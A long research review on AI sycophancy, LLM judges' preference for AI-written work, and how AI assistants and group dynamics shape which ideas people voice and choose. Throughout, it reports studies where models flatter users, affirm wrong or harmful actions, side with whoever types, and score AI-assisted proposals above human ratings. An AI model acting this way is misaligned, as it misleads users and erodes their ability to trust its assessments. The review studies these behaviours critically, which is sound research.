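Human reviewers rated the AI-assisted proposals only 0.04 points higher than the unassisted ones on a five-point scale, with an uncertainty range of −0.31 to +0.40. Revision improved the proposals by 0.18 points, with no significant difference between the two kinds of team. The AI-assisted proposals were not obviously different either, as the best models classified proposals correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison between teams is weak, though, because the two kinds of team worked on the same research question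 in only one of 20 cases.

Chen and colleagues also had four language models judge the proposals. GPT-4.1's scores were the closest to the human ones, so they used it to look for favouritism. It gave AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 and the others 3.76, while the human reviewers gave both groups 3.605. The gap was widest for how broadly a proposal would apply, where GPT-4.1 scored AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the human reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

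The evidence that GPT-4.1 favoured AI-assisted work more than people did is only suggestive. The difference narrowly missed significance when each proposal counted once (p = 0.059) and was significant when each proposal's six ratings counted separately (p = 0.011). The two groups also mostly answered different questions, which may have raised GPT-4.1's ratings of some proposals.

If the favouritism is real, it isn't sycophancy, because the prompt contained the proposal and the scoring guide but no user opinion for GPT-4.1 to agree with. Testing for a preference for AI writing also means varying who wrote the text, rather than the user's opinion as in a sycophancy test. *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes one such test, using older models such as GPT-4. The model sees two unlabelled summaries of the same news article, one of which it wrote, and picks the better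 one. The researchers swap the order of the summaries and average the results, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

A model's preference for its own writing could do harm unless that writing is reliably better than a person's, and even recent models fall short on some real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the group's tasks include planning research projects, which is close to ideation.

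Sycophancy and a model's preference for its own writing can work against each other or together. Suppose the teacher writes a plan for a coding club, has a chatbot write an alternative plan for a gardening club, and asks it which is better. Sycophancy would push the chatbot towards the coding club, while self-preference would push it towards the gardening club. But if the chatbot had helped write the coding plan and the drama teacher had written the alternative, both biases would favour coding. Hiding which club the teacher prefers would then remove only the sycophancy, because the coding plan would still contain the chatbot's own wording.

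### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varied how much an AI agreed with its user during ideation and then measured how close the ideas stayed to the user's prior view. Guo and colleagues came closest, but their assistants agreed with people only by chance.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied how agreeable the AI was and scored the finished work, but the work was emails. They asked 198 people to write two complaints, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and to revise them after feedback from GPT-5.4 mini. They used four versions of the model: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly agreeable, and one told to be strongly agreeable.

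The final emails, as graded by another language model, did not differ detectably in quality between the four versions. Feedback improved the emails by an average of 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The margin of error for the accurate version compared with the default was −0.13 to +0.18 points, so the experiment could have missed a difference half as large as that average improvement.

The versions also differed less than their instructions suggest, and the experiment in effect compared one fairly frank assistant with three flattering ones. On Sharma and colleagues' feedback test, saying that the user really liked a text made the default model's comments warmer in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figures were slightly lower for the two agreeable versions (90.4% and 91.6%), and 65.2% for the accurate version.

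In Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, by contrast, students fixed almost nothing with a chatbot that confirmed their wrong theories about the faults. A complaint about headphones involves few false beliefs for a chatbot to confirm, and its writer already knows what to include. Agreement is therefore likely to do the most harm to ideas that rest on a mistaken assumption, such as a club plan that assumes pupils can stay until five o'clock. This is an inference from two tasks that differ in many other ways.

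| Experiment | Did the AI's agreement with the user vary? | Did researchers record prior views? | What did they measure in the finished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Only by chance | Yes | Values in the ideas |
| Kumar and colleagues | No | No | Originality and variety |
| *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* | No | No | Number, range, novelty and value |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Quality of research proposals |
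| Naveed and Fain | Yes | First drafts only | Quality of emails |
| Bo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as theories about faults | Faults fixed |

A better experiment would record what people favour before they start, then randomly give them an assistant that follows their leaning or one that ignores it. Both assistants would need to offer equally good suggestions, or a difference in the ideas could come from the quality of the help. People who don't know who wrote each idea or what the writer's leaning was would rate the idea's merit and, separately, how close it is to what the writer first favoured. A group working without AI would show whether the assistant that follows people's leanings makes their ideas more extreme or leaves them as they would have been.

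Such an experiment should also ask people to choose an idea at the end, because researchers have studied that stage less. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) covers 61 studies, most of which used language models to generate and refine ideas. Few used them to compare ideas and select one.

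## Why do people trust agreeable AI, and do they want more of it?

A chatbot that ignored the teacher's fondness for coding could help only if the teacher was willing to use it. In most experiments on this question, people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Most of this evidence comes from personal conflicts and policy discussions, so applying it to developing ideas is an inference.

### What the 49% means

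*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. An LLM judge marked whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned to do.

The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, meaning a gap of 49 percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely than a human", which describes a ratio. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying counts. Among answers that took a clear position, people approved 39% of the time and the models 77% to 94%,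 or about 87% on average. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models approved more than twice as often as people. If the models had been only 49% more likely to approve, their rate would have been about 58%.

These percentages leave out most of the answers, which took no clear position. The same counts give this picture of all the answers:

| | Approved | Disapproved | No clear position |
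|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 12% | 19% | 69% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models still approved about twice as often as people did. The gap in disapproval was larger, since the models hardly ever disapproved and people did so about six times as often. The human advisers may have been unusually blunt, because Reddit users vote for replies they enjoy reading, and a friend might have been gentler.

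Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

### Taking the user's side

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested the effects of such support. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's home three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns.

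People who discussed their own conflict with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 2.04 and 1.45 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

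People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also had more trust in the approving chatbot's ability and integrity, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

Like several of the belief experiments, these compared the agreeable chatbot with one told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. No group thought about the conflict without AI, so the experiments can't show whether approval made people surer of themselves or disapproval made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the live conversations, it is also unclear who was right in the conflict, and some of the people the critical chatbot persuaded to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

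### A neutral tone and an AI label

Cheng and colleagues tested two possible remedies. In one experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-sounding style and half had a neutral, machine-like one. In another, the researchers told some people that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had, although the text was the same. People trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they were told it came from an AI, but neither the label nor the style significantly changed how much approval affected their judgments.

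Tone may still matter for what people are willing to use. The regression results in the 2025 version make it possible to work out how much higher people rated an approving reply than a disapproving one in each style, in points on the rating scales:

| Rating | Machine-like style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.09 |
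| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

Much of the preference for approval disappeared when the disapproving reply sounded like a concerned friend. This result is only suggestive, because in the published version only the difference in trust in integrity remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, people may dislike a cold delivery as well as the criticism itself. A warm style might help keep the teacher using a frank chatbot, but it would not stop a flattering one from misleading the teacher.

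### Accuracy and approval

In their email experiment, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in final quality between four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. They also tested how well each version resisted a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question. The version told to put accuracy before agreement ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default model, 44.7% for the mildly agreeable version and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one. Without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55% on a separate test of general knowledge, so the instructions had not noticeably reduced any version's knowledge.

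Another 200 people each talked with one of the four versions about three policies: stricter content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. They rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default model.

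Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the default. However, the default's average ratings were already above four out of five, leaving little room for improvement, and each version had only about 50 users, so a small preference for extra agreement could have gone undetected.

People changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the default, but the overall test for differences in lost confidence fell just short of significance after correction (p = 0.056). In the email experiment, people added about 15 words to their drafts after feedback from the accurate version, compared with seven after feedback from the mildly agreeable version.

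Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between how well chatbots resisted pressure and how users rated them an "accuracy-approval gap". The accuracy figures came from factual questions and the ratings from policy debates, so the gap doesn't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the chatbots' manner and their willingness to disagree, so we can't tell from the experiment whether users disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbots expressed it.

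### Do people want more agreement than they already get?

People may dislike being challenged but not want more agreement than current models give, which would reconcile these results. In the experiment on 30 everyday decisions, extra sycophancy slightly lowered people's wish to use the chatbot again, which is consistent with this explanation.

In a 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Braeden Hall and William Hart compared a chatbot that validated people's thinking, one that challenged it, and a default model. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), describes how 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of the three. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more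 and wrote longer, more developed messages. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and how deeply people engaged.

Hall and Hart lean towards the view that AI has become agreeable because people want validation. Their results fit that view, but they also fit the possibility that default models already give people the validation they want.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had a short conversation about a personal problem with each of three unlabelled chatbots, then chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. This partly contradicts the idea that people only dislike being challenged, since the neutral chatbot should then have done as well. Those who chose the sycophantic one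 tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

But the researchers had a second AI model remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, because they considered a default model's replies too sycophantic to count as neutral. So the experiment shows that people like some affirmation, but not that they want more than AI usually gives them.

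| Agreeable chatbot compared with | Study | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One that condemns the user's actions | Cheng and colleagues | Agreeable |
| One that challenges the user | Hall and Hart | Agreeable |
| One that puts accuracy first | Naveed and Fain | Agreeable |
| Neutral and challenging ones | Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable, by a small majority |
| A default model | Hall and Hart | Little difference |
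| A default model | Naveed and Fain | No significant difference |
| A default model | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Default, very slightly |

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had 1,003 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply. In increasing order of validation, the replies were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic", which glorified the user. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or affirmative level, then fell. Perceived warmth also tended to peak at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level.

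People therefore seem to want some affirmation as well as an absence of challenge, and default models already provide about enough of both. The evidence that models provide enough is weaker than the evidence that people want some affirmation, because it depends partly on small experiments that failed to find differences.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. If demand for agreeableness levels off near the default, companies have little to gain from making models more agreeable, but they could still lose users by making them franker. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

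### The effects of weeks of agreement

Most experiments end after one conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, except for a control group that had none.

People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral one, and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. Over the three weeks they felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier chats. By the end, the average gap between how well they felt understood by other people and by their chatbot was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

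They were also slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people, at 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with others. The researchers preregistered the satisfaction measure only as exploratory. The comparison with the neutral group is useful for isolating the effect of affirmation, but less suited to showing whether ordinary AI use changes people's social lives.

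A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how this could affect someone with an idea. After one conversation about a personal situation, users of the sycophantic chatbot expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had talked the matter through enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 SD). Nobody has tested whether the same happens with plans, but if it does, the teacher may never mention the coding club to the colleague who knows that the last bus leaves at half past four.

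### Can users recognise sycophancy?

People are fairly good at noticing flattery in somebody else's conversation. Yu and Rau's readers gave steadily higher sycophancy ratings as the replies became more validating, with an especially large jump between the affirmative and sycophantic levels. They rated each reply on six statements, such as whether the assistant was just telling them what they wanted to hear. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also developed its measure by having 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and a user.

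Neither study shows that people notice flattery about something they care about. The students debugging faulty models mostly failed to notice which chatbot went along with their mistakes, and people discussing politics saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic AI objective or fair, though only 7% of their written comments on it mentioned objectivity. The figure for the disapproving chatbot was 8%, so people described both as fair about equally often.

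Whether people notice sycophancy seems to depend on its form. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which a chatbot changed its opinions to match the user's. When it also complimented the user, the conversation began to feel like flattery. When it kept a neutral tone, people noticed the changes much less and in many cases found the chatbot more authentic. This could explain why users objected to the GPT-4o update in April 2025. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that they noticed the model had become almost impossible to disagree with. People get no such clue from a list of club suggestions that quietly favours coding.

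People who recognize that an AI is sycophantic may also still want its praise. One user in Caddy (2026), *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, finds AI sycophantic but enjoys the "dopamine hits", though this is a single anecdote.

### The case for encouragement

Some encouragement is deserved, particularly when an idea is new. A first version is usually rough, so its faults are a poor guide to what it could become, and criticism at that stage may end an idea before anyone has learned much about it. Models can also be too discouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave excessively discouraging replies slightly more often than its predecessor.

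Encouragement can be right even when an idea will probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a club has a one in ten chance of working, and that a working club would be worth 100 hours of the teacher's time. If asking pupils takes two hours and would show whether the club would work, asking is worthwhile, because its expected value is ten hours. A chatbot can honestly recommend asking them while saying that the odds are poor. The same odds would not justify the $30,000 that ChatGPT reportedly advised spending on the excrement-on-a-stick idea.

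This encouragement isn't sycophantic if a drama club with the same odds would get the same response. But equal encouragement for every promising idea doesn't help anyone choose between them, so the teacher will need a franker comparison before committing to one.

There is little direct evidence. Yu and Rau's results suggest that people trust a moderately supportive AI at least as much as an effusive one, but they tested replies to people's conflicts rather than to their ideas. Two other studies offer some evidence against the worry that criticism makes people give up. Hall and Hart's participants wrote more when a chatbot challenged them, and Naveed and Fain's added more to their emails after franker feedback. However, Naveed and Fain's participants were being paid to finish and had to get feedback at least twice on each email. Someone developing their own idea can drop it, and no experiment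 has counted how many good ideas people abandon after early criticism.

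## How do social biases affect which ideas a group voices and chooses?

Groups can distort the choice of an idea before any AI is involved. Suppose four members of staff meet to pick an after-school club, with the deputy head as chair. One teacher wants a coding club that runs until five, and another teaches drama. The fourth, a new colleague, knows that the last bus leaves at half past four. Several things could stop the group from hearing about the bus.

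### How a meeting loses ideas

Only one person can speak at a time, so people may forget or drop ideas while they wait their turn. Psychologists call this production blocking. For example, the drama teacher thinks of a lunchtime club while the coding teacher is describing the timetable. By the time the coding teacher finishes, the drama teacher has forgotten the idea or decided that it no longer fits the discussion.

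The new colleague may not mention the bus because they are afraid of seeming negative in front of people they have just met. This fear is called evaluation apprehension, and it can keep someone quiet even when they have plenty of time to speak.

Free riding means doing less because you expect others to do the work. The drama teacher might think that nobody will remember who suggested what, or that the other three will come up with enough ideas anyway.

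Conformity affects people who do speak. *Enhancing Creativity and Collaboration in Data Science* (Filatova and Victorino, 2026) describes it as changing one's ideas to match what the group seems to agree on, even when one disagrees. For example, after two colleagues praise coding, the drama teacher says it sounds fine but would have written "gardening" on a secret ballot.

People also defer to status. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) summarises a theory that high-status members dominate what a group produces, whether or not they are more competent. If the deputy head mentions early on that parents keep asking about coding, the others may treat the question as settled.

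Telling these causes apart takes an experiment, because a colleague who is afraid looks much like one who is waiting for a turn or leaving the work to others.

### Why groups produce fewer ideas than people working alone

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers test this by comparing a real group with a nominal group, in which people generate ideas separately and the researchers then pool them, counting duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

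Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Tübingen, Germany, to find out why. The first tested the effect of free riding. Forty-eight schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, either alone or in groups of four. Some expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas, and others expected them to assess only the pooled total.

| Expected assessment | Ideas per real group | Ideas per nominal group |
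|---|---|---|
| Each person's ideas | 32.3 | 84.3 |
| The pooled total | 23.7 | 64.7 |

The boys did free ride, since their output was about a third higher when they expected a personal assessment. But the nominal groups still produced more than twice as many ideas as the real ones. When the boys expected a personal assessment, nominal groups averaged 13.3 good ideas, compared with 3.0 for real groups.

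The next experiment tested evaluation apprehension in 36 students who worked alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and others believed that psychology classes would watch a video of them. Averaged over four topics, either belief reduced the number of ideas from about 47 to 26.

Fear of judgment can nearly halve what a person says, but that doesn't prove it explains the gap between real and nominal groups. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if members of a real group already fear one another's judgment, adding outside judges should affect them less than it affects people working alone. A third experiment, with 64 students, found no reliable sign of this, but it had only two groups in each of its eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

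The fourth experiment isolated production blocking by imposing it on students who sat in separate rooms. Each had a microphone and four lights showing who was speaking. Some could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Condition | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Real group | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing one another | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing one another | 45.7 |
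| Separate rooms, speaking at any time, not hearing one another | 102.7 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106.0 |

Having to wait to speak cut output by more than half, even among students who couldn't hear one another and so had no reason to fear the group's reaction. A shortage of time can't explain this, because people in the real groups talked for only 73% of the session. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of research, also identifies this waiting, called production blocking, as the major cause of the loss.

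Social bias may matter more in a staff meeting than in these experiments, where most of the loss came from a rule about taking turns. The students were equals and had been told not to criticise, whereas a staff meeting includes a deputy head and has no such rule. Diehl and Stroebe also counted ideas without asking the groups to choose one, so their results don't show how social bias affects that choice.

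Production blocking can make a group lose anyone's ideas, so it isn't a bias in itself. It becomes one when some people get more turns to speak than others. If the deputy head and the coding teacher do most of the talking, most of the lost ideas will belong to the other two. This is an inference, because Diehl and Stroebe did not vary status.

Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson on brainstorming groups. Some members believed that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before, some believed that one unnamed member had, and some heard nothing about experience. Groups produced the fewest ideas when members thought all the others were experienced and the most when they had heard nothing. Members who believed experts were present also reported more reluctance to offer ideas. Collaros and Anderson attributed this to inhibition, but Diehl and Stroebe point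 out that people may simply have thought the experts didn't need their help.

### When people know whose idea it is

Prejudice about the person proposing an idea can do harm even when everyone speaks freely. If the new colleague does mention the bus, the others may give the warning less weight because of the colleague's gender or race.

In *Cues to gender and racial identity reduce creativity in diverse social networks*, Baten, Aslin and colleagues (2020) studied how cues to gender and race affect where people look for inspiration. They asked 180 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects over five rounds. In each round, participants worked alone, then saw the ideas of two people they were following and could add any new ideas that came to mind as a result. They then rated the ideas of all six people available to follow and could change which two they followed. Half of the participants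 saw only the ideas, while the other half also saw avatars showing each person's gender and race.

Whether or not they saw avatars, participants favoured the people who had produced the most distinct ideas. But among those who saw avatars, the odds of continuing to follow someone were 82% higher if that person was of the same gender, after accounting for performance. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Race had no significant effect.

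Participants who saw avatars also had ideas that were more similar to one another's. The paper's title calls this reduced creativity, but the result doesn't show that each person's ideas were worse. The ideas may have been more similar partly because people of the same gender had more similar ideas to begin with, so following them gave participants less varied inspiration.

People who stay with sources of their own gender are not necessarily prejudiced against others. The two trials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers stopped collecting data in the second once its results matched the first.

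In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups pass over their best member. They enrolled 824 people online and analysed the 748 whose groups finished. Each group had two men and two people who did not use "he/him" pronouns. Members discussed by text chat which items would help them survive being lost at sea, then rated their own willingness to lead. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one to complete a final task that determined everyone's bonus. All four also did this task individually, so the researchers knew who would have been the best choice.

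Men did no better at the task than the others. The table compares results when members could see one another's chosen names, avatars and pronouns with results when they appeared under random animal names. The breakdown of the losses comes from *The gender bias that won't die* (Bhatia, 2026), an article based on an interview with Qian.

| | Identities visible | Animal names |
|---|---|---|
| Elections won by men | 65% | 55% |
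| Performance lost because the best person was not a candidate (points) | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Performance lost because the group voted for someone else (points) | 9.5 | 4.2 |

Hiding identities seemed to make voting fairer, but it didn't make the best people more willing to stand. Men rated themselves as more willing to lead in both conditions. The effect on elections is less certain than the paper implies. Only the 65%, not the 55%, is significantly above half, but a simple test comparing the two gives p = 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance.

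According to Bhatia, participants sometimes thought one member was the most competent but expected that person to lose and voted for somebody else. A group can therefore make a biased choice even if no member is prejudiced, as long as members expect the others to be. In the staff meeting, the drama teacher might prefer the new colleague's plan but support coding because they assume everyone else will.

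This experiment was about choosing a leader, so applying it to ideas is an inference. But as with a leader, somebody has to put an idea forward and the others have to choose it.

Qian and colleagues also had three small AI models from early 2025 simulate the participants, using their personal details and discussions. When identities were visible, groups simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the human group nearly half the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their choices also fell short of the best in a similar way to the human groups' choices.

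Groups played by Claude Haiku 3.5 lost only 2% by their choice of leader, which the paper interprets as correcting for bias. A simpler explanation may be that Claude's groups had a much easier choice, since at least one man and one other member tied for the best score in 93% of them, compared with 36% of human groups. When animal names hid members' identities, Claude's groups elected men 73% of the time, up from 57%. An AI that helps a group choose may therefore add its own bias, even when identities are hidden.

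### When an AI takes part as a member

An AI member does not fear embarrassment and can offer ideas whenever the group runs out. However, people may leave the work to it, as they would to a talented colleague.

In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 96 students on a university course. Groups of up to five students had 15 minutes to post ideas for a digital product anonymously on a shared board. Some groups saw new ideas immediately and others only between rounds. Half of the conditions included an AI member based on GPT-4o, whose ideas carried a label. In groups that saw ideas immediately, the AI posted one idea for every three from the students.

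The AI's ideas were more original than the students', averaging 0.64 compared with 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in live sessions, students with an AI in their group produced fewer ideas of their own, by about 0.61 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.07 to 1.22). In the round-based sessions, the AI had no clear effect on the number of ideas.

The paper also reports that seeing the AI's ideas made the students' own ideas less original. The evidence for this is weaker because the estimated drop was 0.24 standard deviations in round-based sessions and 0.17 in live ones, and both uncertainty ranges included zero.

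La Scala and colleagues suspect that the AI's posts interrupted people's thinking, and compare this to production blocking. But all the students could type at once, so nobody had to wait for a turn. Diehl and Stroebe's experiment can't show whether other people's ideas are distracting when nobody has to wait, because it had no condition in which people could speak at any time and also hear one another.

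The room or facilitator might also explain the result, since each of the four conditions had its own. With only 23 groups, a few talkative ones could have made the live sessions without AI look unusually productive.

In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025) found a larger drop in a smaller experiment. They had 24 people brainstorm in groups of three in a text chat, on topics such as increasing a café's sales. Groups averaged 17.4 ideas without AI. When members could ask GPT-4o mini for suggestions, groups averaged 8.1 ideas of their own, though the quality did not change significantly. People's own ideas made up about 40% of the total when AI was available, which implies roughly 20 ideas per group, more than groups produced without AI.

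Members also reported putting in slightly less effort with AI (5.03 out of seven, compared with 5.67 without it), though the difference was not quite significant. Kamada and colleagues suggest that the AI encouraged free riding. But while the order of topics varied, every group worked without AI in the first round and with it in the second, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the drop.

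In two later rounds of the study, people's ideas scored higher for originality when they used AI in a group than when they used it alone (3.94 out of 7, compared with 3.19). Those rounds also always came in the same order, so this comparison has the same weakness.

Filatova and Victorino asked 40 data science students about free riding after they brainstormed in groups or alone, with or without ChatGPT, with ten students in each condition. In the groups with ChatGPT, students reported relying on it significantly more than on their peers (p = 0.042). One said that knowing ChatGPT would be available later made them reluctant to start thinking for themselves.

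The test shows that students relied on ChatGPT more than on one another. That doesn't confirm that AI increases free riding, as the paper claims it does. The researchers found no significant difference in free riding on peers between groups with and without ChatGPT. They also required the groups to use ChatGPT after five minutes, because people in a pilot session had mostly ignored it, so students may have relied on it partly because they were told to use it.

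The sessions with and without ChatGPT did not differ significantly in reported evaluation apprehension, production blocking or conformity. With ten students per condition, this result provides little evidence about whether such differences exist.

Two of the three studies found that people produced fewer ideas of their own when an AI joined the group, and the third is consistent with people leaving some of the work to the AI. None shows that free riding was the cause, because members also had to spend time reading the AI's ideas, and someone who improves a suggestion may be working as hard as someone who invents one. In one earlier experiment, people brainstorming alone with a model also produced slightly fewer ideas of their own, so the effect may not depend on being in a group.

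### Do people conform to AI?

In the self-diagnosis experiment, almost half of the people the AI voice contradicted changed their minds. But they may have done so because they thought the voice knew better, rather than to fit in, which is conformity in the stricter sense.

In a classic test of conformity, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. Researchers have repeated the test with robots in place of the actors, and *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises their mixed results. One experiment found no significant conformity to the robots, but another with a different setup did. In a third, children conformed but adults tended to resist.

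Chatbots that discuss opinions may exert more pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. People felt more pressure to agree with the majority when there were several agents, and the agents influenced younger participants more easily.

Designers can also control how the agreement appears to develop. In one experimental condition in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), only one agent opposed the participant at first, and the others gradually switched to its side. This could look to a participant like colleagues changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

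Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they all run on the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the deputy head asks five such agents about the coding club and all five approve, their approval is closer to one opinion than to five. Staff who treated the replies as independent would make the same error as the users in Batista and Griffiths' theory.

### Whose side would a sycophantic assistant take?

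A sycophantic assistant in a meeting might side with whoever types the question. Nobody seems to have tested this in a group, but research on single users gives some reason to expect it.

The ELEPHANT benchmark includes a test of whether a model supports the user's side of a conflict whichever side that is, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls moral sycophancy. In one pair of prompts, a child is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and a mother asks whether she was wrong to go out with her coworkers. A model that tells both of them they are right is showing moral sycophancy.

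*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion significantly more often when the prompt used "I believe" than when it used "they believe". Claims of expertise made little difference.

Suppose the coding teacher types, "I think we should start a coding club, but my colleague prefers gardening." On this evidence, the assistant would be more likely to favour coding, and less likely to if the colleague had typed the question. The deputy head's title would have little effect on the assistant's answer, but the deputy head may well be the one controlling the laptop. If so, the staff could mistake the reply for independent support for the most senior person present.

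The person who types the prompts may have only slightly more influence on some models' answers than other group members do. In Atwell and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini's answers shifted almost as much when the opinion came from a third party as when it came from the user.

It is even less clear whether the first speaker would also have an advantage. Qian told Bhatia that the first message in her human groups tended to set the tone, and that a thoughtful one drew more engaged replies. She was describing the quality of the discussion, not which opinion won. If an assistant praised the first proposal in a shared chat, people's tendency to conform might lead the others to agree. But the assistant could just as well favour the most recent speaker or the majority, or praise every proposal in turn. Researchers could test this by giving an assistant the same four opinions and varying only who types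 them and in what order.

Members could also consult an assistant separately before the meeting. If it agrees with each of them, the coding teacher and the drama teacher will both arrive believing that an impartial adviser prefers their club.

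## Can AI mediation reduce social bias in group brainstorming?

A group can use AI to change how members share and discuss their own ideas, rather than asking it for an opinion. The AI can rewrite contributions so that nobody recognises the author, collect ideas before anyone speaks, argue against the majority or draw out quiet members. In the larger experiments on dissent and facilitation, groups chose between fixed options rather than generating ideas, so the results are only indirect evidence about brainstorming.

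### Hiding who had the idea

Anonymity should reduce evaluation apprehension and make it harder to dismiss an idea because of who proposed it. Removing names may not be enough in a small group, because colleagues often recognise one another's phrasing. La Scala, Bartłomiejczyk and colleagues therefore built a brainstorming tool in which a language model edits the ideas people submit (*Fostering Innovation with Generative AI*, 2025). The tool also has an AI collaborator that suggests its own ideas.

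In a randomised experiment, groups worked on complex problems with or without the AI collaborator. The collaborator was more innovative than the participants but did not significantly change how innovative they were. A model's editing of their writing strengthened participants' anonymity, but the experiment doesn't show whether this leads people to offer bolder ideas, because the two conditions differed in whether the collaborator was present.

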